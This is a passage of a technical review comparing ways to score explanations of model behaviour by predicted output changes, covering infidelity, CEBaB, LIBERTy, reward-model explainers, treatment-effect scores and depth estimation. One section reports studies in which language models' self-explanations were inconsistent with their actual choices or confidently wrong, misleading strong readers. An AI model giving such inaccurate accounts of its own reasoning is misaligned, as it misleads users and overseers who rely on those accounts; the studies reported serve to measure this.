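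To score contributions properly, the tester replaces I in the prediction with a list z that has a 1 for each feature moved to the baseline and a 0 for each feature left alone. The predicted change is then the sum of the moved features' contributions, here 3 + 3 = 6. Yeh and colleagues make this adjustment and recommend against comparing slopes with contributions.

### The original experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested infidelity on three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They averaged results over 50 images and estimated each infidelity from 1,000 perturbations. For contributions, the perturbations blanked out random square patches. Some results were:

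| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 |
| Weights chosen to minimise infidelity | 0.46 | 2.27 |

The explanation in the last row was bound to rank first because it minimises infidelity, the score used for the ranking. According to the appendix, the researchers multiplied each explanation by the constant that gave the lowest infidelity before scoring it. This removes the amplitude part of the error, so the scores cannot show whether an explanation's predicted changes were the right size.

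The rescaling also puts a lower bound on the no-change baseline. The tester can set the constant to zero, which predicts no change, so no rescaled explanation can score worse than that baseline. On CIFAR-10, the baseline must therefore be at least about 16.03, the highest score in the table. This gives the best weights a change skill of at least 1 − 2.27/16.03, or about 0.86. The gradient and integrated gradients may have had almost no change skill.

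SmoothGrad lowered infidelity or left it unchanged for nearly every method and dataset, but the size of the reduction varied widely. With slopes on MNIST, it reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. With contributions on CIFAR-10, it reduced integrated gradients' infidelity only from 16.03 to 15.90. As the neighbourhood used for averaging widened on MNIST, infidelity first fell and then rose.

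They also compared an ordinary MNIST classifier with one trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes designed to cause mistakes. Infidelity was between five and nine times lower on the resistant classifier for every explanation method. They take this as evidence that such training makes explanations more faithful, but a resistant classifier's output should also change less when its input is perturbed, which would lower the no-change baseline and every method's infidelity. The gradient's infidelity was about five times that of the best weights on the ordinary classifier and six times on the resistant one, so the ratio hardly changed.

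In one experiment, the researchers built images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at explanations and judged which half each model used. They were right 88% of the time with the weights that minimised infidelity. With the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, they were right between 47% and 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

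The perturbations in this experiment removed the left or right half of the image, so the winning explanation addressed exactly the question the participants faced. The result supports choosing perturbations to suit the user's question. It is weaker evidence that lower infidelity generally helps people, because three of the four explanations did no better than chance.

### Sampling noise and cost

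A tester can try only some of the possible perturbations, so most infidelity scores are estimates. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) criticise infidelity for the noise this sampling introduces and propose a replacement. They tested 4,744 combinations of model, explanation method and settings on images of skin lesions and records of home-equity loans, training a linear model and a neural network for each type of data.

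Iselborn and colleagues measured the noise in infidelity on the skin images only. From a pool of 640 perturbations, they repeatedly drew between 20 and 640, recalculated infidelity and recorded how much it varied. The ranges for different explanation methods overlapped heavily, which made the methods hard to tell apart without many perturbations. They note that this procedure understates the noise, because large draws from the same pool share most of their perturbations.

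However, overlapping ranges can make a comparison look less certain than it is. If two explanations are scored on the same perturbations, much of the noise cancels in the difference between their scores, as it does when two language models are compared on the same questions.

On the skin images, a run with infidelity took 4,925 seconds on average, compared with 594 seconds for the proposed replacement, which needs 40 model evaluations per image instead of 640. But infidelity uses the same perturbations for every explanation, and f(x − I) does not depend on the explanation, so a tester can compute the 640 outputs once per image and reuse them. Each further explanation then takes only some multiplication. The replacement perturbs features in the order of their weights, so an explanation with a new ranking needs new evaluations. By these counts, infidelity needs fewer model evaluations in total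 after 16 explanations of an image.

The replacement, directed prediction change, moves features to their average values one step at a time and checks whether the output moves in the direction implied by each weight's sign. Because it uses only the order and signs of the weights, tripling every weight would not change it but could sharply increase infidelity.

For methods other than LIME, the two scores gave moderately similar rankings of explanations, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 when both are ordered from worst to best. For different settings of LIME, the correlations ranged from 0.83 on one model to −0.70 on another. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to faults in infidelity, such as the narrow range of its scores.

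In one of their examples, some LIME settings shrink all the weights almost to zero. Infidelity ranked the resulting explanations last, while directed prediction change ranked some others below them. The researchers prefer the second ranking because users can easily see that an empty explanation has failed, but may believe a plausible one that is wrong. However, zero weights predict no change in the output, and an explanation that predicts changes better than this baseline should rank above it.

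However, Iselborn and colleagues computed explanations from the models' raw scores but measured the changes in probabilities. The curve that converts raw scores to probabilities has a slope of at most ¼. For small perturbations, correct raw-score weights therefore predict changes at least four times the actual size. This gives them a change skill of −8 or lower, so zero weights should have ranked near the top.

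Rescaling each explanation before scoring it, as Yeh and colleagues did, would correct the mismatch but also automatically rank zero weights last. Iselborn and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled. If they did, the fact that zero weights ranked last is not evidence of how well the other explanations predict changes.

### Why infidelity preferred a shuffled explanation

Selbæk and Hammer raise a more serious objection. They deliberately damaged explanations and tested which scores detected the damage. They used 13 datasets, four model types, 20 train-test splits of each dataset, and four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. They represented each explanation as one curve per feature, as in their method for rebuilding outputs.

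They damaged the curves in two ways. Adding noise moves each point on a curve up or down at random. Permuting a curve shuffles its heights along the feature's range, so the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one. Noise is in multiples of each curve's standard deviation, and random ranking would give 50%.

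| Score | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| R² on rebuilt outputs | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Infidelity detected noise fairly well but gave the better score to the permuted explanation about two-thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer explain that permuting a curve leaves the sizes of its effects unchanged, and that infidelity mostly tests size.

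The formula doesn't support this reading if the weights are slopes. Suppose a model has slopes of 4 and −2, and the perturbations of the two features are independent with mean zero and a mean square of 1. Weights of 4 and −2 have an infidelity of 0. Swapping them keeps their sizes but gives an infidelity of 36 + 36 = 72, far worse than the 20 from predicting no change. If the score depended only on size, the intact version would score better about half the time, so size alone also couldn't explain a result of 34.7%.

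The result makes more sense if the weights were contributions. Suppose f(x) = 2x, with inputs −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 2 everywhere, and the contributions relative to the average output are −2, 0 and 2. For small perturbations with mean zero, infidelity is proportional to the mean squared gap between weight and slope. With contributions as weights, the gaps are −4, −2 and 0, and their mean square is 6.7. Shuffling the contributions among the inputs only reorders the gaps and leaves the mean square unchanged, so infidelity here tests only the size of the weights. It can still detect noise, because noise that averages zero adds its variance to the mean square.

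A curve that levels off can make the shuffled version score better than the intact one. For f(x) = 6x − 3x² at the same three points, the slopes are 12, 6 and 0, and the contributions are −7, 2 and 5. The mean squared gap is 134 for the intact order and averages 86 over all six possible orders. The intact order is the worst of the six because the slope is steepest where the contribution is most negative. Curves that get steeper have the opposite effect, so a result below 50% would require levelling-off curves, or something with a similar effect, to predominate in the data.

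The paper's description also suggests that Selbæk and Hammer computed infidelity from contributions rather than slopes. SHAP values are contributions, the height of a curve is a contribution, and they convert LIME's slopes into contributions before building its curves. They describe no step that turns any of these back into slopes for infidelity. If they had used the slopes of the curves, shuffling would have made those slopes steep and jagged, and infidelity should have been clearly higher for the shuffled curves. In the example of f(x) = 2x, the intact curve would have scored 0 and every shuffled one more than 0. This is an inference from the published method and results, and checking their released code should settle it.

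Faithfulness correlation is a useful comparison because it also scores changes. In this study, it replaced random groups containing 30% of the features with their average values, then correlated the change in output with the sum of the group's contributions, which is a suitable use of contributions. It caught the permuted explanations 99.8% of the time. Faithfulness correlation also uses larger perturbations and ignores amplitude, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a score based on changes can detect this kind of damage.

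Nor is the R² in the table purely a test of levels. The constant that Selbæk and Hammer add to their summed curves removes any error shared by the whole dataset. If the mean error is also zero on the test data, then:

R² = 1 − Var(e)/Var(f) = 1 − 2Var(e)/2Var(f)

The last expression is the change skill over pairs drawn at random from the test data. Their R² is therefore unaffected by a constant error shared by all inputs, while infidelity is unaffected even if the constant differs between explained inputs. Their R² also compares inputs from across the dataset, whereas the perturbations for infidelity had a standard deviation only a fifth of each feature's own. The gap between 99.5% and 34.7% is thus poor evidence that scoring outputs is better than scoring changes.

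Selbæk and Hammer also measured how similarly infidelity and their R² rank explanations. The rank correlation was 0.43 when they compared the four methods on one model and one split of the data, but only 0.12 when they pooled everything. Differences in scale between models may contribute to this drop. Unlike R², which has no units, infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so pooled infidelity rankings partly reflect how widely each model's outputs vary.

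### When infidelity and other criteria disagree

Even when computed correctly, infidelity can rank explanations in the opposite order from other criteria. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with one small model and two criteria that test a selected set of features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better.

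Their model has four features that are either present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity uses these four removals as its perturbations, and the other two criteria select the two features with the highest weights.

| Weights | Selected features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
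|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its two selected features leaves a score of 1 out of 20. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

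Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of pairs. The first explanation predicts that removing features 3 and 4 together will lower the score by 2 + 1 = 3, but the score actually falls by 19. Infidelity does not count this error because its perturbations remove one feature at a time. If the tester added joint removals, the first explanation's infidelity would rise above zero, and no list of four weights could match both kinds of removal exactly.

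## Experiments on edited texts and reward models

A tester computes infidelity by subtracting numbers from an input. This doesn't work on a sentence, so someone has to write the second input of each pair. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to do this for restaurant reviews, and later benchmarks have built on their design.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

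The researchers started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews. Workers rewrote them to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and tried to leave everything else alone. For example, they might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint, or remove any mention of the lobster so that the reader can't tell what the food was like. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and the majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits.

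Abraham and colleagues trained several language models to predict a review's star rating and ran them on both texts of each pair. Each model returns a list of probabilities, one for each rating, so the output change Δf is also a list. An explanation method estimates Δf from the original review and the aspect that changes. Its score is the average distance between the estimated and actual changes.

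Some of this distance is unavoidable, because an explanation based only on the food becoming bad cannot predict how harshly a particular worker described it. In 176 cases, the collection contains two edits of the same review with the same goal. The two edits usually received ratings within one star of each other, but not always the same rating.

### Three distances

CEBaB uses three measures of distance between the estimated and actual changes:

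- The L2 distance squares the difference for each class, adds the squares and takes the square root.
- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
- The norm difference is the gap between the lengths of the two arrows, whatever their directions.

Suppose a model sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and an edit moves its probabilities from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The actual change is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), which has a length of 0.79.

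| Predicted change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.3), half the actual change | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6), the exact opposite | 1.57 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.007, −0.011, 0.004), almost nothing | 0.79 | 1 | 0.77 |

Only L2 depends on both the size and the direction of the change. Cosine distance ignores size, and norm difference ignores direction, so a prediction of the exact opposite change gets a perfect score on norm difference.

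Abraham and colleagues average the L2 distances without squaring them, so their result is not the change score C. When outputs are lists, C would be the mean of the squared L2 distances, which gives large errors more weight. Error shared by both predictions in a pair still cancels, because the L2 distance is computed from the same change error. The formulas for C in terms of variances and correlations don't apply to the unsquared average.

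### A good score for predicting almost nothing

The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to sort reviews into three or five classes, with the following results. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | L2, three classes | Cosine, three classes | Norm difference, three classes | L2, five classes | Norm difference, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
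| S-learner | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CONEXP | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.94 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

The approximate counterfactual, a simple baseline, finds another review whose aspects match those of the edited version and uses the model's output on that review. CONEXP subtracts the model's average output on reviews with the old aspect value from its average on reviews with the new one. TCAV finds a direction in the model's internal representation that separates reviews that express an opinion on an aspect from those that don't, then measures how steeply each output rises in that direction. ConceptSHAP divides the output among the aspects, much as SHAP divides it among features.

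With three classes, TCAV's L2 distance matches the S-learner's and is close to the best in the table. But its cosine distance of 1.00 means that, on average, its predictions contain no information about the direction of the change. Its norm difference is also almost equal to its L2 distance, as in the last row of the earlier example.

For any two arrows, the L2 distance exceeds the norm difference by at least the cosine distance times the length of the shorter arrow. For TCAV, the L2 distance exceeds the norm difference by only 0.01 with three classes and 0.04 with five, while the cosine distance is 1.00 with both. Unless cosine distance varies strongly with length, the shorter arrow must therefore be very short on average. It can't usually be the actual change, because improving the food from negative to positive raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.9 stars on average. TCAV therefore appears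 to predict almost no change.

This is an inference from the published averages. Abraham and colleagues say only that TCAV struggles and that the reason needs further analysis. One likely cause of the missing direction is that TCAV receives no information about whether an edit makes an aspect positive or negative, so it has to give the same answer for opposite edits.

The paper does not report the score of a baseline that always predicts no change. If TCAV predicts almost no change, its L2 distance is close to that score, which would be about 0.56 with three classes and 0.82 with five. The random method, which subtracts one random list of probabilities from another, is much easier to beat. With three classes, the approximate counterfactual is the only method in the table that beats the no-change baseline, and only by 0.02. With five classes, the S-learner clearly beats the baseline and CONEXP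 equals it.

Near-zero predictions also explain why TCAV has a good norm difference of 0.30 with two classes but does worse than random with five. The norm difference of a near-zero prediction is about as large as the actual change, and the actual changes grow as the classes get finer. A method called CausaLM has the same problem on an older type of network with three classes, where it has the lowest L2 distance, at 0.53, but a cosine distance of 1.00 and a norm difference of 0.52.

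### The S-learner

The S-learner comes from research on treatment effects in medicine and economics. To adapt it to text, Abraham and colleagues use classifiers to label the four aspects of every review, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from those labels alone. They estimate the effect of an edit by subtracting the regression's prediction for the original labels from its prediction for the same labels with one aspect changed.

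Suppose the output is the probability of a positive rating. For a review with good food and a rude waiter, the regression might predict 0.60, and with a friendly waiter 0.80, so the predicted change is +0.20. This review is unusually enthusiastic, and the model gives 0.75 before the edit and 0.93 after it. The output errors are −0.15 and −0.13, but the error in the predicted change is +0.02. Enthusiasm isn't one of the four labels, so the regression leaves it out of both predictions, and most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

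Because the S-learner predicts both outputs, a tester can give it a single-output score as well as a change score. The approximate counterfactual subtracts the model's real output on the original review, so there is no error on that input to cancel. Its change error is therefore the same as its single-output error, which is the error of the borrowed output as a prediction for the edited review.

In the table's five-class results, the S-learner has a lower L2 distance than the approximate counterfactual but a higher norm difference. This may be because the S-learner also averages over all reviews with the same labels. Averaging tends to make the predicted changes too small, which increases the norm difference but can reduce the L2 distance when the details are uncertain.

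Abraham and colleagues do not report how well the S-learner predicts single outputs. They come closest to evaluating both single outputs and changes with ConceptSHAP. A small network that classified reviews using only the four aspect directions from the model's internal representation kept more than 90% of the model's advantage in accuracy over guessing, but ConceptSHAP predicted changes worse than the random method did. This contrast is suggestive, but the accuracy figure counts correct star ratings and comes from a newly trained network, so it doesn't measure output error for the explanation itself. The S-learner would give a cleaner comparison with almost no extra work, because it already predicts the output for each text before subtracting.

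### Generated counterfactuals

Human editing is expensive, and restaurant reviews are short. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with a language model and a set of explicit rules for how concepts such as gender, education and work experience affect one another. A program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text that expresses them. To make the second text, the program changes one concept and updates whatever depends on it, then GPT-4o writes again with the same fictional author and outline. Random word choice is turned off, so the same settings always give the same text.

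They built three datasets this way: interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, medical forum posts for detecting disease, and personal statements for screening job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words.

These pairs can differ in more than one way. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience, so changing the gender may also change the qualifications in the text. An explanation then has to predict the combined effect. In CEBaB, by contrast, workers tried to hold everything else fixed.

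Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best one searches existing texts for a close match that has the desired concept value, and judges similarity with a network trained on the same task. Its average error distance was 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Asking a language model to edit the original text, then running the explained model on the result, gave 0.55.

Gat and colleagues (2023) had found the opposite order on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that language models do well there because they edit short reviews much as people do, so the benchmark favors methods that imitate human editors. LIBERTy may instead favor the matching methods, because GPT-4o wrote both the edited texts and the texts that those methods search. In both benchmarks, the actual output changes are exact for the pairs supplied, but the ranking of methods depends on who wrote the second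 text in each pair and how.

LIBERTy's error distance is hard to interpret because it averages CEBaB's three distances. A value of 0.34 could come from predicted changes of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. The distance also can't be computed for a baseline that predicts no change, because a zero vector has no direction and therefore no cosine distance.

The baseline of predicting no change would matter most for models whose outputs barely change with the edits. Toker and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. When an edit changed a nurse's age, the total averaged 0.30 for GPT-4o and 1.05 for a small model trained on the data. The baseline would therefore have a fairly low L2 distance for GPT-4o on those edits.

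Their second measure, order-faithfulness, is how often an explanation correctly predicts which of two edits will raise a class's probability more. The best matching method was right 74% of the time. The generated edits were right 49% of the time, which is about chance if ties are rare. The main results include no single-output scores. For the matching and editing methods, though, an L2 distance on changes is also an L2 distance on the edited text's output, because the predicted and actual changes both subtract the model's real output on the original text.

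### Explanations that models give of themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. In their test of such explanations, Mayne and colleagues express the gain in a reader's accuracy on altered questions as a fraction of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. For yes-or-no answers, a wrong prediction has a squared error of 1 and a right one 0, so the normalised gain equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error with explanations to the mean squared error without them. Change skill has the same form, but its baseline is a prediction of no change instead of the reader's guess without the explanation.

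Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.365. Much of it did not depend on self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 0.359, while explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer gave 0.317. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small but consistent across all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of self-knowledge.

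Random variation in the answers also limits the gain. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always predicted the most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 0.778. The gain from the model's explanations was 0.356, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Averages also hide explanations that mislead predictors. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. That implies it would also let the car stay on course if the men and women changed places, but in that case it chose to swerve.

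*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that when people and language-model judges predict a model's answer to an altered question, both tend to repeat its original answer. Explanations reduce this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a less favourable result. It studies unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, whereas Mayne and colleagues used structured descriptions of subjects such as patients and employees. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five readers, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations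 were confident, specific and often wrong. A strong reader can infer more from the transcript alone, so trusting a bad explanation does it more harm.

The kind of task also matters. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to written text. Explanations helped readers predict the content of news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones, perhaps because an explanation of one answer can't reveal everything a model knows about the next.

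### Why reward models have no fixed level

Reward models are a better fit for a squared change score, because they return a number. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and developers use these scores to train language models. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. Let r⁺ be the score of the preferred response and r⁻ the score of the other. A common training objective, named after Bradley and Terry, minimises:

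−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that converts a number to a probability. Scores of 5 and 3 give a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, that a person prefers the first response, and so do scores of 105 and 103. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore leaves the objective unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts because no comparison links responses to different prompts, so each prompt's responses form a separate group in the graph of comparisons.

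The comparisons used to train a reward model do not determine the level of its scores, which depends on things like the network's starting weights and how training on one prompt happens to affect scores on others. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which one reward model scored the better answer 2.27 on one prompt and 7.06 on another. Nothing in the training objective makes these two scores comparable. A tester could still score an explanation on single outputs, since the trained model returns a definite number for each. But an explanation that predicted both scores 3 points too low would then lose marks for an error unrelated to the model's preferences.

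The size of the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt is meaningful. Increasing the difference from 2 to 4 raises the implied probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.88 to 0.98, so an explanation that gets the direction right but the size wrong is incomplete. Squared error on predicted differences would ignore the arbitrary constant and still count errors in size.

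### Adding and removing a behaviour

He and colleagues trained language models to explain reward models in this setting. Their explainer takes a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and lists behaviours that might account for the difference, such as giving a step-by-step solution. A separate language model adds a listed behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both edited responses. If the behaviour does account for the difference, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

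Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then goes through preference training on pairs of explanations, which favours behaviours that passed the test in both directions over behaviours that didn't. He and colleagues evaluated the result on 300 new pairs of responses, with three behaviours for each. The results for a reward model called FsfairX, with a small Qwen model as the explainer, were:

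| Explainer | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen, after imitation | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen, after preference training | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Preference training clearly improved the explainer's results, though it optimised the explainer for this same test. The same explainer model also beat GPT-4o on two other reward models, but by smaller margins (41.4% against 35.0%, and 42.9% against 38.1%). On FsfairX, the figures imply that about a quarter of the trained explainer's behaviours failed in both directions.

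The trained explainer's percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of behaviours it generated. Behaviours that the researchers could not test may therefore have counted as failures, in which case guessing the direction would score below 50%. A control with irrelevant edits would have provided a better baseline than 50%.

The test checks only the direction of the change. For the question of how many legs a MacBook has, one suggested behaviour was clarifying the context to avoid a misunderstanding. Adding it raised the score by 5.56, but removing it from the other response lowered the score by only 0.33. Both count as successes, so, as with sign agreement, an explanation could be badly wrong about the size of either effect and still pass. To compute a change score, He and colleagues would need the explainer to predict an amount as well as a direction.

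They also asked a language-model judge which of the two original responses showed each behaviour more strongly. On FsfairX, the judge picked the response with the higher reward 91.6% of the time, almost twice the rate at which the behaviours passed both edits. Two responses to a prompt usually differ in many ways, so a behaviour can be stronger in the higher-reward response without causing the higher reward. The edits test more directly whether a behaviour affects the reward, because they try to change that behaviour and nothing else.

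## Fields that measure both levels and changes

Tests on edited texts rarely score the same predictor on both outputs and changes in those outputs. Researchers in medicine, computer vision and genomics have measured both, and in each field a predictor can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Treatment effects

A doctor who is deciding whether to operate needs to know how much the operation would change the patient's outcome. Let τ(x) be the expected outcome with treatment minus the expected outcome without it, for patients with characteristics x, and let τ̂(x) be a predictor's estimate of that difference. The standard score is the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE), which *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) attributes to Hill (2011):

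PEHE = mean of (τ̂(x) − τ(x))²

PEHE (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects) is the change score C for pairs in which the patient stays the same and only the treatment changes. Lower is better, despite the word "precision". Some researchers report its square root, as in *Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2017).

Many predictors estimate the effect of treatment by predicting the outcome with and without it, then subtracting. For these predictors, *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) proves that PEHE is at most twice the sum of the mean squared errors on the observed and unobserved outcomes, after removing the part due to noise. This is the same upper bound derived earlier for C.

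Researchers can't compute PEHE directly on real patients because they observe each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it, never both. Randomised trials don't solve this problem, because they reveal average effects for groups of patients but not the effect on any one person. Researchers therefore test their methods on simulations, which can supply both outcomes and often use real patients' characteristics.

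#### When the best outcome predictor is not the best effect predictor

Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, simulated a treatment that reduces deaths among very ill patients but does little for healthier ones. Few of the very ill patients went untreated. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted outcomes better than a linear model but estimated the treatment's effect worse. The forest's errors differed between treated and untreated patients, so they did not cancel when one prediction was subtracted from the other. The linear model did not match the shape of the data, but it extrapolated better to the very ill patients.

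A simpler example separates two causes of this reversal. Suppose 90 of 100 very ill patients receive the treatment, and two predictors estimate the risk of death in percentage points. Leaving chance aside, their errors are:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on risk with treatment | 0 | +10 |
| Error on risk without treatment | +20 | +10 |
| Mean squared error on observed outcomes | 40 | 100 |
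| Mean squared error on both outcomes | 200 | 100 |
| Squared error on the effect | 400 | 0 |

Predictor A looks better on observed outcomes because its large error shows up in only ten patients. If researchers could observe both outcomes for everyone, B would score better on outcomes too. B's advantage is even larger on the effect, because its error is the same with and without treatment and so cancels in the difference.

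Researchers can partly correct for the missing outcomes by giving more weight to the kinds of outcome they rarely observe. In Doutreligne and Varoquaux's experiments, this brought little improvement in most cases, possibly because the weighted score still penalises shared errors, which do not change the estimated effect.

These experiments used 1,000 simulated datasets and three collections that combined real patient characteristics with simulated effects. On the simulated datasets where treated and untreated patients were most alike, choosing the predictor with the lowest error on observed outcomes from 120 candidates gave a PEHE 10% above that of the best candidate. Choosing by the R-risk score gave a PEHE 1% above it. The two methods differed by at most about 1% on two of the other collections and by up to about 20% on the third.

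#### How the R-risk removes shared error

The R-risk estimates the error on effects from one observed outcome per patient. Let Y be the outcome and let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Let a(x) be the average outcome of patients like x, treated or not, and p(x) their probability of treatment. Then:

R-risk = mean of ([Y − a(x)] − [T − p(x)]·τ̂(x))²

Suppose half of the patients receive treatment, the risk of death is 20% with treatment and 40% without it, and a predictor estimates an effect of −10 points instead of −20. The average risk is 30%, so the risk is 10 points below average for treated patients and 10 points above average for untreated patients. Half the predicted effect accounts for 5 of those points in each group, leaving an error of 5 points. The square of that error is 25, a quarter of the squared error on the effect, which is 100.

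The factor of a quarter also appears in the earlier identity, where the single-output score equals C/4 plus the squared average error within each pair, averaged over pairs. The R-risk replaces the predictor's average prediction with a(x), so this average error drops out, leaving C/4 plus a constant for noise. When the probability of treatment varies between patients, the R-risk gives most weight to patients whose probability is close to one half.

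The R-risk, which requires estimates of a(x) and p(x), was the best score on average but not in every case. All the scores became less reliable as the treated and untreated groups grew less alike. On two collections, the rank correlation between the estimated and true orderings of predictors fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) recommends rejecting models whose error on new patients is about as large as the variance of the outcome, but warns that the more accurate of two outcome models can still give worse estimates of effects. The rejection rule is sensible when researchers can score only observed outcomes and cannot check effects directly. But it would also reject a predictor like explanation B in the earlier reversal, which predicted changes well.

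### Depth from a single image

A photograph of a room can look identical to a photograph of an accurate doll's house copy of it. A network that predicts the distance to each point in a photograph can therefore get the layout right but the overall size wrong.

Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, introduced a score that ignores this error. At each pixel, let d be the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the true depth. Multiplying every predicted depth by the same number adds a constant to every d. Their scale-invariant error, D, removes that constant:

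D = mean of d² − (mean of d)²

D is the variance of d, so by the all-pairs identity it is half the mean squared change error over all ordered pairs of pixels in the image. For pixels i and j, the change error is dᵢ − dⱼ, which compares the predicted ratio of the two depths with the true ratio on a logarithmic scale. Here is an example with three pixels:

| | Nearest | Middle | Farthest | Mean of d² | D |
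|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth (m) | 2 | 4 | 8 | | |
| First prediction (m) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Second prediction (m) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The first prediction halves every depth, so it gets every ratio right. The second gets two depths exactly right and has a third of the first one's mean squared error, but it puts the farthest point no farther away than the middle one.

Eigen and colleagues found a similar reversal on photographs of indoor scenes. They compared their network with Make3D, an earlier system, and with a baseline that predicted the same average depth map for every photograph. The errors below are root mean squared errors.

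| Prediction | Error in log depth | Scale-invariant error |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth map | 0.430 | 0.304 |
| Make3D | 0.409 | 0.325 |
| Eigen and colleagues' network | 0.285 | 0.219 |

Make3D predicted depths slightly better than the average map did (its skill relative to that map was about 0.10), but it predicted relations between depths slightly worse (about −0.14). Eigen and colleagues note that Make3D assumes a horizontally aligned ground plane, an assumption these photographs often violate. On street scenes, which suit it better, Make3D beat the average map on both scores.

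In the table, the shared error in overall scale accounts for about 37% of Make3D's squared error and 41% of the network's. The scale-invariant score removes this part separately for each photograph, so a network could make one room half its true size and the next twice its true size without penalty.

Eigen and colleagues also tried the score as a training objective. They subtracted only half of (mean of d)², which leaves some penalty for getting the scale wrong. Training this way did not improve the numerical results over ordinary squared error, though they thought the predicted images looked slightly better.

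#### Supplying the scale to current models

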